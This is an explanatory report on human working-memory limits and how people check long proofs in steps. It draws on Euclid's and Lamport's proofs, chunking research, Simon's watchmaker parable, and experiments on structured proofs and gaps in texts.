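# Human comprehension limits and step-by-step checking of complex results

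## What it means to follow a result too large to hold in mind

Step-by-step checking means establishing a long result by judging its parts one after another. Referees do this with mathematical proofs, programmers with code, and auditors with accounts, and people now do it with machine-written proofs. They have little choice, because a proof may run to thousands of steps, while most psychologists who give a number think a person can attend to between three and seven separate items at once.

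A reader can check every line of a long argument and find no errors without ever holding the whole argument in mind. By the last page, she remembers accepting the first page but no longer has its contents in mind. It is unclear what she is then justified in believing about the result, or whether she understands it.

### A proof in six steps

Euclid's proof that no finite list of prime numbers is complete is short enough to print whole. (A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that nothing divides exactly except 1 and itself.)

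1. Take any finite list of primes.
2. Multiply its members together and add 1.
3. The new number has a prime factor.
4. Every prime on the list, divided into the new number, leaves remainder 1.
5. So that prime factor is not on the list.
6. So the list is incomplete.

If the list is 2 and 7, for instance, the new number is 15. Its prime factors, 3 and 5, are not on the list.

A *step* is one move from statements already accepted to a new statement. (Line 1 is only a starting point, but it is convenient to number it too.) A *chain* is the set of connected steps that lead from starting points to a result, and it may branch and rejoin. Here lines 3 and 4 each rely on line 2 but not on each other, and line 5 relies on both 3 and 4.

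A *step check* means judging whether one step follows from what it relies on. To check line 4, for example, the checker notes that each listed prime divides the product exactly, because it is one of the numbers multiplied, and that a number one larger than an exact multiple leaves remainder 1. The checker needs line 2 and a fact about division, and can forget everything else.

Line 3 is less tidy. Why should the new number have a prime factor at all? It does because every whole number greater than 1 has one, and because the new number is certainly greater than 1, but the proof as printed leaves both points out. A practised reader supplies them without noticing. There is a *gap* there all the same: a gap is a place where the text does not state a step that the argument needs, whether or not the reader can supply it. (A reader who loses line 3 altogether may come away thinking that the new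 number must itself be prime, which 15 is not.)

Suppose line 1 had read "Take the list 2 and 7." Every later line would still pass its step check, but the argument would establish only that this one list is incomplete. The general claim depends on the word "any" in line 1, and a person going carefully from each line to the next would not notice that it was missing. Catching that takes a *whole check*, which means judging the result as a unit: whether the steps cover everything, fit together and establish the claim that somebody wanted. The same steps can establish one claim and not another. A person who wanted a recipe that produces a new prime every time would not find one in lines 1 and 2, even though all six lines are sound.

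Checking a result can serve two goals. *Verification* is establishing that the result is correct, whether or not anyone understands why. *Understanding* is grasping why it holds and how its parts contribute. Someone who understands a result can, for example, summarise, repair and reuse it, though philosophers disagree about what more understanding involves. Even a six-line proof can be verified without being understood. Suppose someone who has verified Euclid's proof is asked whether it would still work if line 2 read "add 2". If she has only verified it, she must check the changed proof from the start. If she understands it, she knows that adding 1 prevents every listed prime from dividing the new number, and she sees that adding 2 doesn't prevent division by 2. For example, the list 2 and 7 now gives 2 × 7 + 2 = 16, whose only prime factor, 2, is already on the list.

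### How much a person can hold

*Working memory* is the small store that holds what a person is attending to at one moment. Older papers use the terms short-term memory and immediate memory, whose meanings overlap with it but are not identical. The most famous estimate of its capacity comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956), which reviewed two kinds of experiment that both gave results near seven. In one, listeners identified tones by pitch. They never confused two or three tones, seldom confused four, and made frequent mistakes with five or more. In the other, people repeated back a list they had heard, and for many kinds of material they could manage about seven items.

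Miller's main point was that the listeners' limit and the limit on memory span are different in kind, despite their likeness. The listeners were limited by the amount of information, which he measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to decide between two equally likely alternatives. If memory had the same kind of limit, a person who can repeat seven decimal digits, worth about 23 bits, should manage only two or three words picked at random from a large set, since each word is worth about 10 bits. An experimenter named Hayes tested this by reading lists aloud at one item per second. People could repeat about nine binary digits and about five one-syllable words. The span shrank a little as each item carried more information, but far less than it would have if memory held a fixed number of bits. Memory span therefore depends mostly on the number of items, which Miller called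 *chunks*. A chunk can be made of several smaller items that a person has learned to treat as one. Five words, for example, contain about fifteen speech sounds, yet people recall them as five things. Miller suspected that the recurrence of the number seven was a coincidence.

Later work lowered the figure. People can improve their scores on a memory-span test by rehearsing. Someone with eight items to recall may repeat five under her breath while attending to the other three. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2001) tried to count only what people remember when the experimenter prevents such strategies. Some experimenters briefly show more items than anyone can rehearse in time, some make people repeat a single word during the list, and others draw attention away from the list as it plays. Under these conditions, people remember three to five chunks on average, with individuals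 ranging from two to six.

Cowan's estimate is lower than Miller's chiefly because it measures something narrower. Cowan calls spans of the older kind compound estimates, mixtures of the central store and whatever supplements it, and presumes that such mixtures play an important part in problem-solving and comprehension. A person reading a proof can supplement the central store by muttering to herself, so her practical limit may be nearer seven, though she would still be attending to only about four things at once.

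Seeing how four things relate to one another is harder than holding them in mind, and a step in an argument usually requires seeing how things relate. Halford and colleagues (2005) tested this in *How many variables can humans process?* with graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. A later study that borrowed the task, *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, used cakes. Suppose buyers prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones. If the size of that preference depends on the flavour, two variables interact. If the influence of flavour also depends on whether the cake has icing, three variables interact. Nobody can interpret the three-way interaction correctly by looking at two variables and adding the third afterwards. Halford's team chose the task because it largely prevents people from splitting the problem into smaller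 ones.

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and on a five-way interaction people did no better than chance. The University of Queensland (2005), announcing the results, described the participants as 30 academics and reported that their confidence dropped along with their performance. It also warned that an overloaded person may revert to a simplified version of the task that leaves out some aspects, and so decide wrongly. For anyone checking a proof, this is worse than getting stuck, because a reader who doesn't notice that they have replaced a hard step with an easier one will report that the step is sound.

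The experiment is evidence about how large a single step can be. It doesn't limit the number of steps in a chain, because someone writing a proof, unlike Halford's participants, can usually split a five-way dependence into pieces. In line 5 of Euclid's proof, the reader has to relate a factor, the list, and two facts about remainders, which is easily manageable.

### How chunks stretch the limit

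If the store holds a roughly fixed number of chunks, people can fit more into it by making the chunks bigger. Miller reports a demonstration by Sidney Smith. Eighteen binary digits, such as 101000100111001110, are too many for almost anyone to repeat after one hearing. Grouping them in threes and renaming each group as a digit from 0 to 7 gives 504716, which is easy to repeat. Smith taught schemes like this to twenty people for five or ten minutes. All the schemes lengthened their spans, though by less than expected from arithmetic, apparently because a person who is still working out the last group loses part of the next. Smith then drilled himself until the translation was nearly automatic, and could repeat about 40 binary digits.

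Chess is a more natural example than the digit trick, and it adds a control that the trick lacks. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a position for five seconds, then had them rebuild it from memory on an empty board. With middle-game positions from real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the experimenters arranged the same pieces at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage on real positions therefore did not come from a larger memory in general.

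To find out what the master's advantage was, Chase and Simon timed the placing of each piece and treated a pause of more than two seconds as the boundary between chunks. The master's first chunk in a middle-game position averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, castled kings with the pieces around them, and clusters of one colour. Chase and Simon proposed that short-term memory holds only a label for each pattern, and that the label gives access to the contents in long-term memory.

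The study had only three players, and one result went against the theory, which predicted that the master and the beginner would recall equal numbers of chunks. The master's chunks were larger, but he also recalled more of them, 7.7 per position against the beginner's 5.3. The researchers suspected that he was rebuilding part of each position from general knowledge, or organising his chunks into larger wholes. Later studies by Gobet and Simon, which Cowan cites, found that experts differ in the size of their chunks and not in the number. The result for random boards also needed a small correction. The Psychonomic Society's *Chunks amidst the ruins of Giuoco Pianissimo* reports that Gobet and Simon pooled the experiments in 1996 and found that experts keep a slight but reliable advantage even there. This is apparently because a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, which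 fits the chunking account rather well.

None of these people was reading a proof, so extending the findings from chess to mathematics is an analogy, though a plausible one. A number theorist can treat "every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor" as one item, ready for use in line 3, while a newcomer may need half a page to reach it and have little attention left for lines 4 and 5. According to Cowan, a person forming a new chunk must hold all its parts in attention at once, so it can have only about four. But an existing chunk takes up one place regardless of its size and can become part of a new one. Chunks can therefore grow gradually, with no obvious limit. Someone who knows Euclid's proof well can use all six lines as a single chunk in a longer argument.

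### What paper and notation add, and what they leave as it was

Writing lets people refill working memory from the page, though it doesn't let them hold more at once, as chunking does. Cowan had to exclude experiments in which the display stayed visible during recall, because participants could report what they held in memory and then look back for more. He also mentions people who learned to keep digits on their fingers. These aids distort a measurement of memory, but a reader benefits greatly from having the six lines in front of her, because she can look up line 2 whenever she needs it to follow line 4.

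Good notation and good concepts shorten the chain of steps itself. In *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, Asvin G., a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, discusses a well-known puzzle: can dominoes cover the 62 squares that remain when two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard? Trying arrangements one by one would take a hopeless number of steps, and the solver would learn almost nothing from each failure. Once she colours the squares alternately, she can settle the question in one step. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners had the same colour, leaving 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so dominoes cannot cover the board.

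Nobody seems to have measured how far such aids can stretch the limit on thinking about several things together. A draft forum post, *The Working Memory Hypothesis re: Intellectual Progress*, gives a limit of perhaps ten chunks for ideas worked out with a whiteboard, a number it describes as a guess. More usefully, it suggests that an idea with thirty parts that a person must consider at once is out of reach until somebody recasts it with fewer.

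Recasting several quantities as one chunk hides the relation among them. *Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory of complexity to planning tasks, gives the example of velocity. Velocity is distance divided by time, a relation among three quantities. A driver who reads it off a dial deals with only one quantity, which is enough to know her speed. But she can't tell from the dial how her speed would change if the same trip took longer. To work that out, she has to unpack the chunk and consider all three quantities together.

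The same is true of line 3. A reader who treats the fact about prime factors as a single chunk can use it, but she isn't checking it as she does so. If she learned it wrongly, she carries the error forward. Having every line on the page also leaves her to work out how the lines relate to one another. Halford's participants had the data displayed in graphs and still could not handle five interacting variables. Paper and chunking together can let a reader get through an enormous chain one small portion at a time, but checking the whole remains difficult because it requires her to see how the portions fit together.

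### Disputes about the number

The capacity figures are well known but not settled. Cowan listed seven views opposed to his own. Some hold that the true limit is one of time, with memories fading unless people refresh them. Others hold that each kind of material has its own limit, or that the limit varies so much with the task that no general figure is meaningful. The evidence for four also depends on counting chunks, and for most of the experiments he reviewed, Cowan inferred from the design, without direct evidence, that people had not grouped the items. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, described the measurement of chunks as a continuing issue.

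Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compare Cowan's model, which limits working memory to four units, with Pascual-Leone's, which allows seven. In their first task, long and brief viewing gave matching estimates of capacity, which counts against the explanation that the models differ because their experiments showed people the material for different lengths of time. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories* credits Grossberg with a proposal that keeps both numbers, in which short-term memory holds about four items on its own and about seven with the help of learned groupings from long-term memory. *K-clique percolation in free association networks* reviews three mechanisms that might explain why there is a limit at all (decay, a scarce mental resource, and interference between the items held) and finds none of them fully satisfactory.

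Psychologists dispute whether people can hold four items in mind or seven, which might matter for a six-line proof from Euclid but does not for a proof of six thousand steps. Three other questions matter more to a reader of the longer proof. Do missing steps destroy understanding, given that even a six-line proof has gaps and most readers never notice them? Are sound steps enough, when changing one word in line 1 can leave every step sound but make the result much weaker than the one wanted? And if no one person can hold the proof in mind, who or what must check it?

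## Cutting a result into steps a person can check

A checker has to receive a proof of six thousand steps in pieces, and the author usually decides how big the pieces are and where each one ends. A checker who receives a badly divided proof may have to divide it again before she can judge it.

### How big a step should be

Errors are harder to spot in an argument with large steps. In *How to Write a Proof* (1993), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport recalls preparing a half-page proof from a well-known topology textbook for an introductory class. He had written five pages, filling in detail for the students, when he realised the proof was wrong. Some twenty years later, he wanted a convincing incorrect proof for a lecture and went back to the book. He reread the half page several times and could find nothing wrong. Then he began rewriting it in smaller steps and found the error again within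 minutes.

When Lamport and a colleague, Martín Abadi, rewrote their own finished proofs in smaller steps, they found serious mistakes in almost every one, though the theorems were true. In their next project, conjectures that had convinced them both in a blackboard sketch often proved false. Lamport concluded that most errors come from stopping this breakdown too early. His rule is to expand a proof until the lowest-level statements are obvious, and then go one level further. The extra level is a precaution, because people who already think a theorem is true tend to miss the gaps in its proof, as Lamport (2011) points out in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*.

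The damage this does in published mathematics is hard to estimate. Lamport (2022) looked at 84 papers in one small field, and his data suggest that about a third of published papers contain an incorrect theorem or proof. He did not choose the papers at random, and he calls the data meagre.

Splitting a proof into small steps can also make it harder to follow as a whole. Ayala-Rincón and Silva, in *Why We Need Structured Proofs in Mathematics*, note that too little justification leaves readers to fill gaps, while too much can obscure the big picture. Lamport met the second problem when he began proving things about computer systems. In a note on *How to Write a Proof*, he says he wrote his early proofs as a plain sequence of lemmas, got lost in the details, and could no longer tell what he had proved and what he hadn't. Jim Grundy, in *A Browsable Format for Proof Presentation*, argues that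 even the best author cannot choose a level of detail that suits every reader, and would let readers choose how much to see.

The solution is to keep the steps small and group them. Lamport finds proofs easiest to read with about four to ten steps at each level, where each step may have its own proof at the level below. This range is close to estimates of working memory, but he bases it on experience. With ten steps to a group, four levels can hold ten thousand of the smallest steps, so the reader of a six-thousand-step proof would never face more than ten at once.

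### Two watchmakers

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) uses a parable to explain the advantage of grouping. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches of 1,000 parts. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he must start again. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

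Suppose the phone has a 1 per cent chance of ringing while either man adds a part. The chance that Tempus adds 1,000 parts without interruption is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million (Simon gives 44). Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch: a hundred small subassemblies, ten larger ones and the watch itself. But each has only ten parts, so his chance of finishing one without interruption is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent.

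Simon multiplied three ratios to calculate that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora. Hora must complete 111 times as many assemblies, but Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption (an average of 100 parts against five) and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts to complete each assembly. The product is about 3,600, which Simon rounded up, but the method has a larger fault.

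Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer engineering course at MIT, sets out a correct calculation. Let S(k) be the average number of parts a man must add, counting repeats, to get k of them together. Adding the last part takes 1/0.99 tries on average, and before each try he must assemble the other k − 1. So

S(k) = (1/0.99) × (1 + S(k − 1)), with S(0) = 0,

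which works out as S(k) = 100 × (0.99⁻ᵏ − 1). For ten parts this gives about 10.57, and 111 times that is about 1,174. For 1,000 parts it gives 2,316,257. Tempus therefore takes about 1,970 times as long, roughly half of Simon's figure.

Simon's ratio of 20 is wrong because he compared only the work lost when the phone rings. Most of Hora's attempts are never interrupted, and each of those uses all ten parts. Across all attempts, Tempus uses an average of about 100 parts and Hora 9.6, so the ratio should have been a little over ten. Simon's lesson still holds with the smaller ratio. But grouping adds work, and if the phone never rang, Hora would be slower than Tempus because he makes 1,110 joins instead of 1,000.

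Simon extended the parable to the search for proofs, where a partial result plays the role of the stable subassembly. The parable also fits checking fairly well. A reader who stops in the middle of thirty unbroken pages loses track of which assumptions are in force and what the letters stand for, and has to go back. If she has finished a lemma, she can remember its statement and forget how she checked it. An interrupted reader still has the page, so she loses less than Tempus does, and the figure of 1,970 is not an estimate for readers.

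More importantly, the comparison fails because a wrong step in a proof can go unnoticed, while Tempus sees his watch fall apart. If the 1 per cent were the chance of an unnoticed error in each step, grouping the steps would not by itself improve the odds that every step was right. Grouping saves the checker labour, but it makes the result safer only if it helps her notice more errors. An author may also use the same lemma in fifty places, and an error in it would undermine all fifty, whereas each of Hora's subassemblies goes into one watch.

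### Where the cuts should fall

Another of Simon's examples shows when cutting works. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about five hundred are enough. An intermediate statement that somebody can test separately is rather like the click. When the final answer is wrong, testing these statements narrows down where the mistake is. But the clicks help only because the right setting of one dial doesn't depend on the others.

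Few real systems divide as cleanly as that. Many are what Simon called *nearly decomposable*, meaning that their parts affect one another weakly compared with what happens inside each part. He describes a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run. Over the long run the rooms affect one another only through their overall temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

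In a proof, the statement of a lemma plays the same role as the thermometer. If the rest of the argument uses only that statement, a person can check the lemma's proof separately and then stop thinking about its contents. Some proofs are harder to check in parts. For example, an author may have to choose a number on page 5 small enough for estimates on pages 12, 20 and 31, each of which restricts the others. She can still divide the text into lemmas, but whoever checks the choice has to consider all the restrictions together. Halford's participants failed at this kind of task when it involved five variables.

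Cutting a result in the wrong place creates new interactions between the parts. Saltzer points out that a book has two hierarchies, a physical one of pages and lines and a logical one of chapters and paragraphs. A team that splits a hundred-page proof into ten blocks of ten pages is using the physical hierarchy, so some blocks will begin partway through an argument. Saltzer also warns that the correct hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands that look equally plausible. Even a good hierarchy leaves out some relations. Simon observed that an outline can show relations among the major parts and within each part, but not between a detail of one part and a detail of another.

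### Lemmas, levels and maps

The oldest tools for cutting a result into steps are the definition and the lemma. A definition names something complicated so that later steps can refer to it briefly. A lemma is a smaller result, proved separately, that later steps can cite. Each gives the reader a chunk she can use without going back over the details, provided she remembers the definition exactly and the lemma with all its conditions.

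In 1983 the mathematics educator Uri Leron proposed writing whole proofs in levels. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) reprints his example, which adapts Euclid's argument to show that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4, as 3, 7, 11 and 19 do. The top level gives only the plan, which is to assume that a finite list contains all such primes, then construct a number M that no prime on the list divides but that must have a prime factor of the same kind. That factor is missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption.

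Between the levels, Leron put a passage he called an elevator, which explains where M comes from. Multiplying the listed primes and 4 together and adding 1, much as Euclid might, gives a number that no prime on the list divides. But this number leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, so it needn't have a prime factor of the right kind. Adding 3 instead of 1 fixes this, but then 3, which is on the list, divides M, so he leaves 3 out of the product. For the four primes above, M is 4 × 7 × 11 × 19 + 3 = 5,855, which is 5 × 1,171, and 1,171 is a new prime of the right kind. The second level checks that M has both properties. The third proves a lemma used in the second, that if numbers each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so does their product.

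Leron wanted proofs to communicate better. Lamport wanted them to contain fewer mistakes, and he thought Leron's format was no better than ordinary prose for that purpose. In Lamport's own format, every statement has a number and a proof, and the proof lists the statements it relies on. Here is the top level of his proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, slightly reworded. It assumes that r is a fraction with r² = 2 and derives a contradiction.

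1. Write r as m/n, where m and n are whole numbers with no common divisor greater than 1.
2. 2 divides m.
3. 2 divides n.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict step 1.

A reader who wonders about step 3 can open it and find three smaller steps:

- 3.1. Choose a whole number p with m = 2p. (By step 2.)
- 3.2. n² = 2p². (Since 2 = r² = m²/n² = 4p²/n².)
- 3.3. So 2 divides n. (By 3.2 and the lemma that if 2 divides the square of a whole number, it divides the number.)

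A reader who finds step 3 obvious can leave its proof closed. Step 2 has a similar proof that uses the same lemma, and step 1 takes five smaller steps, one of which has three of its own. Lamport often writes proofs more than six levels deep. He also requires the last step of every group to prove that group's goal, which forces the author to write out part of the check of the whole proof.

A strict hierarchy has trouble showing that steps 2 and 3 share a lemma. Mathematicians working in Lean, a language for proofs that a program can check, often use a map called a blueprint, which does show such connections. They write the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, divided into small definitions and lemmas, and list the entries that each one relies on. Software then draws a graph of the entries, with colours marking the statements and proofs already written in Lean. In a blueprint of the proof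 above, arrows would run from the lemma to both step 2 and step 3. A contributor can take one entry and prove it from the statements it relies on, even if nobody has proved those yet. An arrow shows only that one entry relies on another, so a person has to read both statements to learn what the first uses from the second.

### Whether structure helps readers understand

Leron admitted that he knew no way to prove or disprove the benefits he claimed for proofs in levels. Later writers cited these benefits as if research had confirmed them, but Fuller and colleagues could find no experiment that had. They ran two studies, using Leron's proof about primes and a calculus proof that zero is the only solution to a certain equation.

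In the first, they interviewed 18 students, 12 of them in a pilot. Fourteen complained that the proofs written in levels jumped around. One said that by the time he reached the lower part, he had forgotten the claim it supported, and he drew arrows on the page to keep track. Some students liked the opening summary, mostly those reading the calculus proof, whose methods they already knew. Others understood the summary only after reading the details it was supposed to introduce.

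For the second study the team recruited 300 mathematics students from 50 highly ranked American departments. Each read one proof online, in a version assigned at random, and then answered questions without looking back. About two-thirds of them read a version in levels. The percentages answering correctly were:

| Task | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, levels | Primes, ordinary | Primes, levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
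| Choose the better summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Carry the idea to another problem | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Say how claims are justified | 85 | 84 | 54 | 40 |
| Apply the proof to a diagram or example | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

Only two differences were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. Students were better at recognising a summary of the calculus proof when it was presented in levels, though that result only just passed the usual threshold and was one of nine comparisons. Students who had to apply the primes proof to an example scored 28 points lower with the version in levels, which is harder to attribute to chance. Fuller and colleagues suggest that students can follow the ordinary version as a recipe for that task, while the version in levels scatters the steps across the page. Students' ratings of their own understanding did not reflect these differences.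 In every group, about three-quarters said they fully understood the calculus proof, and about half said so of the primes proof.

The test put proofs written in levels at a disadvantage, because the students had read ordinary proofs for years and were seeing the new format for the first time. Two of the paper's reviewers and many people who had heard the team present the research also thought the top level of the primes proof was needlessly complicated. Still, other new formats have done no better. Fuller and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment with on-screen proofs that highlighted the logical connections and offered explanations on request. Students who used them scored no higher than students who read plain text, and significantly lower than students who heard the proof in a lecture. An experiment that replaced general proofs with worked examples had better results for unfamiliar material,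 but only three or four students read that version.

None of this tests Lamport's claim, which is about finding errors. A checker may reasonably prefer a structured proof even if a student learns more from a plain one. The evidence for his claim is still mainly his own experience. He reports that readers looking for mistakes like his format much more than ordinary proofs, while those who want to skim like it less. One referee found his proofs tedious, but another thought the format might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable. His note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof* records that when he lectured on the format again in 2011, the mathematicians listened politely but were still not ready to try it.

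### Errors at the boundaries

When people cut a proof into steps, they can easily make a mistake where one step relies on another. If one person proves a lemma for positive numbers and another applies it to a number that might be zero, each can check their own part and find nothing wrong.

Lamport found a small gap in a proof in Michael Spivak's *Calculus*, a textbook with a reputation for rigour. Spivak proves in four sentences that a function whose slope is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. He uses the Mean Value Theorem, under which the slope somewhere between two points equals the average slope between them. The proof doesn't mention the theorem's conditions, one of which is that the function must not jump. The conditions hold here, but readers need a theorem from 36 pages earlier to see why. The omission would matter for a function with a sudden drop, which can have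 slope 1 on both sides of the drop but a negative average slope across it. Lamport adds that in a proof about a program, forgetting a condition as small as "this set is not empty" can mean a serious bug.

An author can also mistakenly use a step where the assumption behind it doesn't hold. In the proof above, "2 divides m" is true because r² = 2 is assumed, but it is false for the fraction 3/5. Lamport's numbering guards against this mistake because it doesn't allow an inner step to be cited from outside the part of the proof that contains it. For instance, the proof of step 3.3.4 may cite steps 1, 2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3.1 to 3.3.3, but not 2.4.1.

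His format also lets an author state at the head of a part what the part assumes and what it proves. A checker can do the same for a proof in any format:

1. For each part, write down what it receives: the definitions, the earlier results and the assumptions in force.
2. Write down what it hands on, as a statement that makes sense to someone who hasn't read the part, with every condition included.
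3. Check the part using only what is on its list. If it needs something else, add that to the list. If it never uses something, find out why.
4. Wherever a later part uses the statement, compare the two lists condition by condition, and make sure that each letter still means the same thing.
5. Compare what the last part hands on with the claim that somebody wanted.
6. If anyone changes a statement, repeat step 4 everywhere that statement is used.

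For the square root of 2 the lists are short:

| Part | Receives | Hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma | ordinary arithmetic | if 2 divides the square of a whole number, it divides the number |
| Step 1 | r is a fraction | r = m/n, and m and n have no common divisor greater than 1 |
| Step 2 | r = m/n; r² = 2; the lemma | 2 divides m |
| Step 3 | r = m/n; r² = 2; 2 divides m; the lemma | 2 divides n |
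| Step 4 | m and n have no common divisor greater than 1; 2 divides both | a contradiction |

Suppose step 1 had proved only that "r = m/n", which is true of any fraction and easier to prove. Steps 2 and 3 would still work, because neither uses the condition about divisors. But there would be no contradiction at the end, since 2 can divide both numbers in a fraction, as in 6/4. Three people checking steps 1, 2 and 3 separately would each correctly report that their step was sound. The person checking step 4 would find the error, but only by looking up what step 1 had proved.

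## Finding missing steps, and whether readers fail without them

Listing what each part of a proof relies on and what it establishes for later parts can expose a condition that the author forgot to prove. It works less well for a step that never occurred to anyone, because nobody will have listed it. Suppose the six-line proof about primes omitted line 3, which says that the new number has a prime factor, and line 5 no longer mentioned a factor. The proof would then read: "Multiply the listed primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any listed prime leaves remainder 1. So the list is incomplete."

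Something has to connect the last two statements, and the easiest thing to supply is that the new number must itself be prime. The theorem would follow at once, so a reader who guesses this has no reason to suspect her guess. If she tests it on the smallest primes, taken in order, she will become more confident:

- 2 + 1 = 3
- 2 × 3 + 1 = 7
- 2 × 3 × 5 + 1 = 31
- 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211
- 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 + 1 = 2,311

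Multiplying the first one, two, three, four or five primes and adding 1 gives 3, 7, 31, 211 and 2,311, which are all prime. But 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, which is not prime because it equals 59 × 509.

The correct connecting step is that every whole number greater than 1 has a prime factor. The number's smallest divisor greater than 1 must be prime. If it were not, a smaller number greater than 1 would divide it and therefore also divide the original number, so it would not be the smallest. For 30,031, the smallest such divisor is 59, a prime that is not on the list. Euclid proved this step in Book VII of the *Elements*, his textbook of geometry and arithmetic, and used it in his proof about primes in Book IX.

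A common textbook version of the proof makes the wrong guess more tempting. It begins by assuming that the list contains every prime. Under that assumption, no prime other than the new number itself can divide it, so the author can correctly write "so this number is prime" before reaching a contradiction. A reader who remembers that sentence but forgets the assumption will wrongly believe that numbers built this way are always prime.

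She still believes a true theorem, and she can recite something that sounds like a proof of it. Her mistake would show only if she used the argument, for example to produce large primes by multiplying small ones and adding 1. So a missing step can damage readers' understanding without weakening their belief in the result. Most experiments on how often this happens have used ordinary prose.

### What a missing connection costs

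People constantly supply unstated connections in conversation. According to Clark and Haviland's *Comprehension and the Given-New Contract* (1977), a listener divides each sentence into given information, which the speaker presents as already known, and new information. The listener searches memory for something that matches the given information and attaches the new information to it. When nothing matches, the listener usually infers a connection from what is already in memory. Clark and Haviland call this building a bridge.

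Experiments published in 1974 measured how much longer readers take when they have to infer a missing link between two sentences. Sixteen people read pairs of sentences, pressing a button when they felt they had understood each one. In some pairs the link was explicit, for example "Horace got some beer out of the car" followed by "The beer was warm." People took an average of 835 milliseconds to understand the second sentence in these pairs. They took 1,016 milliseconds when they had to infer the link, as when Horace got out picnic supplies and readers had to work out that the supplies included beer.

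To check whether the first version was quicker only because it repeated the word "beer", the researchers ran the experiment again with "Horace was especially fond of beer" as the alternative opening, which contains the word but doesn't put any beer in the scene. Readers still took about 140 milliseconds longer when they had to make the bridge. In a third experiment, with 27 people and sentences containing words such as "again" and "still", they took about 70 milliseconds longer.

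The experiments timed how long people took to feel that they had understood, so these tiny delays are only weak evidence that small gaps in prose do little harm. A reader who built the wrong bridge would have pressed the button too. Clark and Haviland note that a listener could build any number of bridges and that two people may settle on different ones. After "Mavis liked Marvin very much. What he did was give her a diamond brooch", one listener infers that the brooch won her affection and another that it was his response to it. They guess that listeners look for the most direct bridge that assumes no more than necessary. That would explain why a reader would decide that the new number is prime.

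Bridging works in conversation because the listener trusts the speaker to have a connection in mind. The connection also only needs to be plausible. Picnic supplies, for example, often include beer, but not always. Someone checking a proof can't assume that a connection exists, because that is what she is checking, and the connection has to hold in every case.

### Repairing a text

Readers who don't know a subject can miss a great deal when a text leaves out many connections. In *Using Kintsch's Computational Model to Improve Instructional Text*, Britton and Gülgöz (1991) used psychologist Walter Kintsch's model of reading to find the places in a 1,000-word passage where readers had to infer something, and repaired them all. In an experiment with 170 undergraduates, those who read the repaired version recalled much more than those who read the original.

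A second measure is closer to what this report means by understanding. The researchers asked the passage's author and seven experts how its ideas fitted together, and compared their answers with those of US Air Force recruits who had read either the original or the repaired version. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, recruits who read the repaired version scored above 0.5. Those who read the original scored only 0.1, so they had read everything the author wrote but learned almost nothing about how he thought its ideas fitted together.

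A later review, *Designing learnable texts* (1999), covers experiments that applied the same method to other subjects and languages. It reports that readers learned better from texts with the missing connections added, especially if they lacked background information. For those readers, then, understanding does largely fail without the missing steps.

### Readers who did better with the gaps

Not all readers are like the recruits, so filling every gap is not always sensible advice. In one experiment in *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (Danielle McNamara, Eileen Kintsch, Nancy Butler Songer and Walter Kintsch, 1996), junior-high-school students read one of four versions of a science text. One version made the links between neighbouring sentences explicit, for example by replacing a pronoun with its noun. Another made explicit how each passage related to the theme. The third did both, and the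 fourth did neither.

Students who knew little about the subject did better with everything explicit, as Britton and Gülgöz would have predicted. But students who knew more did better with the version that left the most out. That version helped them mainly with drawing inferences and solving problems, and much less with recalling the text. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022) reports the researchers' explanation that too much help may deprive learners of the depth that comes from connecting ideas themselves.

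Later tests make the benefit of gaps for knowledgeable readers look less general. This matters to anyone writing proofs, because if the benefit were general, the same added sentence would help one reader and hinder another. In *Reversing the Reverse Cohesion Effect* (2007), Tenaha O'Reilly and McNamara tested 143 college students and also measured their reading skill. Only students who knew the subject well but were less skilled readers benefited from the gaps. Skilled readers who knew the subject did better with the fuller text. One explanation is that skilled readers make connections whether or not the text forces them to, while the others need gaps to prompt them. In 1996 the benefit appeared on questions that required inference, but in 2007 it appeared only on questions about what the text itself said.

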